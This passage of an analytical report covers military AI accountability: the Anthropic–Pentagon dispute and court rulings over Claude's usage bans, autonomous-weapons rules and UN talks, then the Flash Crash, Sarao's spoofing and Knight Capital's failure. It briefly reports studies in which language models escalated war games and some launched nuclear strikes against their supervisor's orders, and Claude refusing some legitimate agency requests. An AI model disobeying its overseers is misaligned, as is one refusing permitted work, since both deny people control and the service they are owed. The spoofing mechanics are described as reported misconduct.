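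The separate databases, the late replacement system and the uncorrected label look like negligence over many years and several administrations. The decision to go ahead despite warnings is more serious. If CNN's sources are right, senior officials knew the target data was years old and attacked anyway. A commander can have a good reason to act on uncertain intelligence when a missile launcher may drive away within the hour, but a building in a naval compound cannot move, and waiting a day to check it would have made little difference. On those facts the choice was reckless. But it is not known which officials received the warnings, whether they approved this target or what checks they believed their staff had done, so the published evidence does not yet establish that any particular person was reckless.

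There are few outside limits on such choices. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a status that locks in its use across the military, according to Bot Mutiny. In November, governments meeting at the United Nations were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their working definition covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target, so even a strict treaty would not apply to Maven.

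## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military limits

Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, within narrow military workflows through Maven in the war on Iran. Because users can easily give Claude new tasks, it matters who has the authority to prohibit some uses. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over this in two courts in 2026, and Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

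### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

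Anthropic had no practical way to enforce these bans. It could not see what military users typed, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the rules. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts to buy AI. The private negotiations stayed polite while both sides argued their case in public.

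An Anthropic executive worsened the dispute by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Lin noted that the official record doesn't show what the executive was worried about.

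On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it.

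Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Pentagon had up to six months to switch to other suppliers. The war on Iran began on 28 February, with Claude still in use.

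Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March in Lin's court in San Francisco and in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. It filed in both courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit alone.

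### Two laws, two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252, the law in her case, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and openly refusing a contract term is not covert. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so, in four pages, while still negotiating with the company.

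Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later dropped that argument because Anthropic had no access to installed models. It argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivering it. But the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The government's remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic, which Lin traced mainly to the company's public criticism. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

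Lin said repeatedly that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She did not hold that it had to use Claude or accept the two bans.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as reading this law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help it much, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one indefinitely. The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since the Pentagon had later considered and rejected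 Anthropic's objections.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems better, because every AI developer shapes its models through training, and most train them to refuse some requests. A definition that ignores motive could therefore cover almost the whole industry.

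The rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But on free speech, the courts disagreed about much the same events. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. The refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not for why Hegseth's announcement required a firm that caters for an army base to stop using Claude for its accounts. Lin was considering that wider order, which may account for part of the disagreement.

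For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against doing any business with the company. Further appeals are likely. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because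 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss a software company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, stating that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

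A contractual limit could also be awkward in a war, even if the company offers exceptions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. No commander could wait for that during a missile attack. Lin, however, found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations.

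A model can also refuse a task because of its training, even if the contract allows it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could get people killed, and testing may not reveal every case. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

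This worry is a good reason to choose another supplier or insist on a version with fewer built-in refusals, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk, particularly as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model. The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules seemed to deal with it.

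### The case for the supplier

Anthropic's argument about weapons rested mainly on reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, so it was in a good position to know, and it could state the model's limits without claiming command over the military that used it.

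Some outside research also raises doubts about the models' reliability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models, including Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5, found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are much older than the ones the Pentagon was negotiating over, and a text-based war game is weak evidence of how well a model would steer a drone. The results are a good reason to require strong evidence of reliability before letting such a model fire weapons, but they can't show that the current Claude would fail.

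Amodei thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was never written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would protect people poorly. More reliable software would not resolve this objection, because it would only make the surveillance more effective. However, legislators are normally responsible for deciding how far surveillance should go. A company can decline to take part, as Anthropic did, but the government can still ask someone else.

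The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two bans would have restricted it very little, and the dispute was about who sets the limits. If the department gives way to one supplier on two limits, it may have to bargain with the next over many more.

A supplier's right to refuse to sell for a use it thinks dangerous is compatible with a government's right to refuse to buy on those terms. The problem is harder when the government punishes the supplier for refusing, because other suppliers will take note. Anthropic had commercial reasons to look principled, and it sells to customers who value caution, but the legal threat to its business was real. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

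### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal was "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract the department signs, so if officials have followed it, the other suppliers have accepted "any lawful use" in some form.

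Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon still found a replacement for Anthropic.

Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018 had a similar result, since the programme carried on with Palantir. A single supplier's refusal can delay a military use and draw public attention to it. To prevent the use altogether, every capable supplier would have to refuse, and each has a strong financial reason to take work the others turn down. Lasting limits therefore have to come from public rules.

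### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot.

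The directive is more specific about testing. Developers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must keep each attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or request the operator's input. Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces receive them. These requirements address several of the faults behind the Patriot shoot-downs.

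Supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks do not need the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for any weapon if there is an urgent military need. Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon under the directive, so an army could use something like Lavender without triggering the review.

Once a weapon has passed, the commander decides where and when to use it, against which targets and at what risk to civilians. The law of war still applies, and the directive requires those who use the weapon to take appropriate care but sets no numerical limits.

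Anthropic's ban was stricter, because it ruled out lethal autonomous warfare with Claude altogether, while the directive allows it after review. The directive is also department policy, not a statute, so a use could violate it and still be lawful. The defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, which has asked only to be told of changes within 30 days. The directive doesn't cover surveillance of Americans, which falls under separate laws.

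A policy like this depends on people to apply it. Bot Mutiny reports that the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the department had filled only three of ten responsible AI posts by February 2026. This evidence is indirect, because the council does not run the weapons reviews, but it suggests that internal checks on AI were not a priority. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

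### The United Nations talks

A treaty would be harder for one government to rewrite. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of experts had until 2026 to work out what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain.

The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 called for states not to use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of war, and to keep "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the others. States could, for instance, limit the types of target and the length and area of an operation. This is more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", but much would still depend on the commander, who would choose the targets within those limits and weigh the danger to civilians. The drafts also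 did not cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

The convention's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026) explained beforehand that they would consider what could become the basis of an agreement. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted a large majority in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

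The 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might create some stigma and influence what allies are willing to buy, but it would not bind two of the armed forces most likely to use such weapons.

### Why arms control is harder for software

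Even a government willing to accept limits on military AI would want to know whether its rivals were keeping their promises. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, compare AI with nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but hostile states cannot yet use their methods to settle a dispute.

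Autonomous weapons are hard to inspect partly because their software can be updated. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and its owner could remove the approval step overnight, so an inspection would reveal little about what the drone would do a few days later. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the atomic bomb, and that AI may change a great deal while diplomats are still negotiating.

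They suspect that it may be too early for formal limits and are more hopeful about confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information and cooperate to reduce the risk of war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose 2024 paper they discuss, want to go further, with a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of people, an agreed scale of autonomy and more openness about which weapons exist. A more aggressive proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. That might discourage a bid for world supremacy, but it would hardly restrain a commander who lowers a threshold during a local war.

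Openness seems the most practical place to start, because a government can disclose which of its weapons can attack without approval, and what tests they have passed, without waiting for a treaty. Rivals couldn't check these disclosures, and a government that plans to break its word has good reason to publish reassuring ones. But a government's own legislators and auditors could check them if the law gave them access to the test results.

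## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the failure of Knight Capital

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the ruin of the broker Knight Capital in August 2012 are two famous failures of algorithmic trading. Financial regulators could trace both almost step by step because exchanges log every order and investigators can demand the logs. Legislators who want to check a military AI system are in a weaker position, because they depend on the armed forces to hand over the records. The trading programs that investigators blamed followed simple fixed rules, did not learn, and outperformed people only in speed and volume.

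### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The crash began in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. They trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract is worth 50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 on the afternoon of the crash. Large investors sell E-minis to protect themselves against falling share prices without selling the shares. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, decided to do this on 6 May, when worries about Greek government debt had already pushed the market down.

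The standard account comes from the staffs of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), who released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May, Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The firm had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders as well as programs that took price and time into account.

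Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less and try to hold very little at any moment. By 2:41 they had bought about as much as they wanted and had begun to sell, competing with Waddell & Reed for the same few buyers. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes. The high-frequency firms then traded mostly with one another, passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

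Waddell & Reed's program treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. That usually works, but here the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly. Nine per cent of 27,000 is about 2,400, so this trading alone would have let the program sell 12 times as many contracts as the high-frequency firms had taken on in net terms.

Other buyers were disappearing. According to the joint report, standing bids for E-minis had fallen to about $58 million just before the low, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. With so few bids left, a small sale could move the price a long way. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate two weeks later that the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts.

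That drop set off a CME safeguard called stop logic, which paused E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers came back, and by 2:55 the E-mini had returned to its pre-crash price.

The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, to between 9 and 10 per cent below its opening level. More than half of that fall happened in four and a half minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported that the index closed only 348 points down.

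The most extreme prices in individual shares came while the futures were already recovering. Many market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices to buyers and sellers, had programs that stopped trading when prices looked wrong. Some of these firms had to keep a quote on the exchange, so they posted prices they never expected anyone to accept, such as a bid of one cent. Once the real bids were gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at these prices. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. At one point Apple traded at almost $100,000 a share.

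Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds because the trades were priced at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level. They let sales at half the 2:40 price stand, leaving those sellers with their losses.

### The size of the sale and its speed

The exchange, CME Group (2010), disputed the regulators' emphasis on one seller. It called the sale legitimate hedging and pointed out that the sale made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume during the sale. The second figure is very weak evidence, because Waddell & Reed had set the program to aim for 9 per cent of volume, so its share would have been just as small however badly the sale disrupted the market. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

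Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order large but basically unremarkable, which is fair about its size, but its speed was unusual. A simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) illustrates how much speed can matter. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent, while selling 220,000 over five minutes lowered it by 9.2 per cent, more than three times the drop for less than twice as many shares.

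High-frequency traders attracted much of the public's anger. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, found that these firms did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. So the firms probably didn't start the crash by doing something new, but their habit of getting rid of contracts quickly didn't help when the market needed buyers who would hold them.

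Links between markets also failed. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than a fund holding the same 500 stocks, traders buy the E-mini and sell the fund until the prices match. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found evidence that this trade broke down about a minute before the pause. After that, Waddell & Reed could rely only on buyers in Chicago, and the sale became extremely expensive for the firm.

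The recovery is usually credited to the five-second pause, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) suggest another possible cause in *The Flash Crash*. They found that reports of trades in the fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they could not trust the prices on their screens. Aldrich and his co-authors call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may still have been necessary. But prices in the two markets took several more minutes to realign, so the pause can't have fixed everything at once.

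### Navinder Sarao's phantom orders

In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, whom the joint report had not mentioned, with fraud. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent LaBerta (2015) used Sarao's emails and the exchange's records to explain how he carried out the fraud.

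In June 2009, Sarao asked a software company for a "cancel if close function", which would withdraw an order if the market price came near it. The company set up a program that placed several huge sell orders at once, starting three or four price steps above the lowest genuine offer. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders with it. Other traders could see the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, so they saw a large number of contracts for sale, but almost nobody could buy them. A typical order in this market was for seven contracts, while Sarao's were often for 500 or 600.

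Traders who saw so much supply tended to lower their prices. Sarao repeatedly sold contracts while the program was running and bought them back slightly cheaper, then did the reverse after he switched it off. On 4 May 2010 he bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made about $877,000, or $13.49 a contract, when the smallest possible price move was worth $12.50. farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, found much the same on other days and concluded that his effect on prices was usually close to that minimum. He made about $40 million between 2010 and 2014 by trading this way on an enormous scale.

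On the day of the crash he ran the program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. At the end it was displaying six sell orders of 600 contracts each, nearly as many contracts as all the visible bids combined. From 1:33 to 2:45 he also placed 135 other large sell orders and cancelled 132 of them. He made a profit of about $879,000 that day.

CME had already complained to Sarao's broker in March 2010, after its system produced 1,613 error messages in five minutes, apparently because traders were trying to accept orders that had already gone. Sarao replied that he had only been showing a friend what "the high frequency geeks" did all day. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, CME reminded him that orders entered before the market opened had to be genuine. He told his broker that he had phoned the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass", and he went on spoofing for years.

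British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao in April 2015. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in a parallel civil case a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million and banned him from trading for life, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). He spent four months in a London jail. In 2020 a Chicago judge added only a year of home detention because he had helped the government catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

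### How much the phantom orders mattered

Sarao's guilt does not establish what caused the crash. The government argued that his orders helped create an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which drove buyers away and so let the price collapse. He admitted contributing to the imbalance, but he was making a deal with prosecutors and had a strong reason to accept their version.

The government's academic support came mainly from Terrence Hendershott of the University of California, Berkeley. He concluded in a declaration, quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, that the program had contributed to the imbalance and to the conditions that regulators blamed for the loss of buyers. According to the criminal complaint, on sample days in April and May 2010, sell orders exceeded buy orders by an average of 3,000 contracts when the program was on, while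 the average imbalance was about 500 when it was off. Prices generally fell while it ran and rebounded when it stopped.

Aldrich and his co-authors tested the link between imbalance and price with the full order book, on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. In simplified form, their main equation was

r = a + b × d

where r is the change in price over five seconds, d is the number of sell orders minus the number of buy orders in the five seconds before, and b measures how strongly one predicts the other. For 2,400 extra sell orders at the price levels Sarao used, the estimated fall was 0.0135 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, and the E-mini lost about 500 of them in the minutes before the pause. The estimate was statistically significant only if the sample included 6 May. Similar imbalances had also appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

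An effect that small could still add up, because Sarao kept his orders in place for more than two hours. If it recurred every five seconds from 12:17 to 2:40, it would total about 23 basis points. The E-mini fell by 361 basis points in that period, so by this rough estimate his orders would account for less than a tenth of the slow decline before the crash.

Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, argued that Hendershott's own estimates were just as tiny and that the choice of sample days looked like cherry-picking, according to FindKnowDo's *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"*. He also pointed to price rebounds. The government's theory would predict one when Sarao switched off his main program at 2:40:12, but the steepest fall came just afterward. Sarao's other spoof orders continued, which slightly weakens this point.

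The best argument for the government's side is that a market close to collapse may not behave as it does on an average day. Aldrich and his co-authors concede that other programs might have reacted to the phantom orders as a warning sign and driven ordinary traders out, and that nobody can now disprove this. But nobody has shown that it happened. Most likely, Sarao made a fragile market slightly more fragile, and the crash would probably have happened without him.

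### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million while processing 212 small orders from ordinary investors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of the program, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone reactivated it after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

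In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The engineers reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. The software ran on eight servers, and a technician forgot to update one of them. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, so nobody noticed.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them, so the warning was missed. Patriot crews in 2003 had made the opposite mistake of believing a false alarm.

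At 9:30 seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg, which sent order after order without keeping count. The faulty code made about four million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

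Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They guessed that the new code was causing the problem and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

When Knight finally stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It accounted for over half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent. Some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones, but Knight bore most of the loss. A rival took it over the following year.

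### What each controller chose

Waddell & Reed was at worst negligent. Its purpose was honest, the regulators did not accuse it of breaking any rule, and few people in 2010 would have expected a hedge to upset the whole market. But the firm gave its selling program a crude instruction. It had sold as many contracts more gradually before, so it knew of a safer method, and a price limit would have stopped the program from selling into a collapse.

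Sarao deliberately deceived other traders, which makes his conduct misuse whether or not he contributed to the crash. He harmed the people who sold for too little or paid too much because of his orders. Aldrich and his co-authors argue that even if Sarao's phantom orders did trigger the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. That is a good reason not to blame him for a trillion-dollar panic, but it doesn't excuse the spoofing.

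Knight is harder to judge. Nobody there wanted the trades, and the firm was its own main victim. Yet in October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it had fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could fail in a similar way. The SEC called the violations "willful", which in American securities law means that a firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule. The published evidence supports a finding of serious negligence. Recklessness would require that managers had understood the danger in the order program and left it alone, and the SEC did not find that they had.

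### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule against what happened at Knight. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule requires a broker connected to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, or that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

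Knight had listed its controls and checked that they worked, but never asked what would happen if the order program itself failed. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, rather than that it complied. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). This was less than 3 per cent of what the accident had already cost, so the penalty was unlikely to have been the main lesson. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

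The European Union wrote that idea into law. Since January 2018, it has required firms to test trading algorithms outside the live market before using them, monitor them in real time, and have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move too sharply. A proper test of the old code would probably have exposed Knight's fault, and a kill switch could have ended the episode in its first minutes if someone had been willing to press it. However, each check takes time, which is a problem for firms that compete on speed.

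Britain kept these rules after it left the European Union, but they did not prevent a similar accident in London. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares filled in the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls worked far better than Knight's and blocked $255 billion of the order, but they let the trader dismiss the warnings about the rest. A program then sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Several share indices dropped briefly. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

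### Circuit breakers in later shocks

The market-wide circuit breaker in force in 2010 did not stop trading during the Flash Crash. It required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even a fall that large would not have triggered it. Under rules in place since 2013, all American share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. Trading halts again at 13 per cent, and the market closes for the day at 20 per cent.

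Regulators also introduced breakers for single shares within weeks of the crash, and replaced them from 2013 with moving price bands. For most of the day, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Regulators also banned the one-cent quotes. These rules should make another one-cent Accenture trade almost impossible. They would have done less to limit Knight's losses, because breakers respond only to prices, and a firm can lose a fortune while prices stay fairly normal.

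*Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* predicted in 2012 that the reforms would help but that a different trigger could still cause another flash crash. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. With so many pauses, traders could not work out what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than the shares inside them. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading in a paused share.

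The market-wide breaker worked as designed in March 2020, when the pandemic set it off four times in eight trading days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, but the S&P 500 still ended 16 March down 12 per cent. A pause can help when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly missing, as in 2010, but it can do little about a fall with a real cause except give people time to think.

In April 2025 the S&P 500 lost more than 10 per cent in two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, but it fell by less than 7 per cent on each day, so the market-wide breaker did not trip. The following Monday, shares jumped within minutes on a false report that the president was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. The market-wide breaker is triggered only by falls, and the swing was too small to trip most of the bands on single shares.

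When cryptocurrency prices plunged on 10 October 2025, there was no circuit breaker that could halt trading across all exchanges. Within about a day, the exchanges' programs closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. Each forced sale pushed prices lower and set off others, the same kind of feedback as in 2010.

By 2026 researchers were testing similar safeguards for trading agents built on large language models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes limits that cap each simulated agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost more than 3 per cent of a full position. Another safeguard, which might have helped on that Monday in April 2025, stops agents from trading on news from only one source. An exchange receives only the orders sent to it, so the firm running the agents would have to build in most of these limits itself, as Knight should have done.

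## Alleged misuse inside Jane Street and Two Sigma

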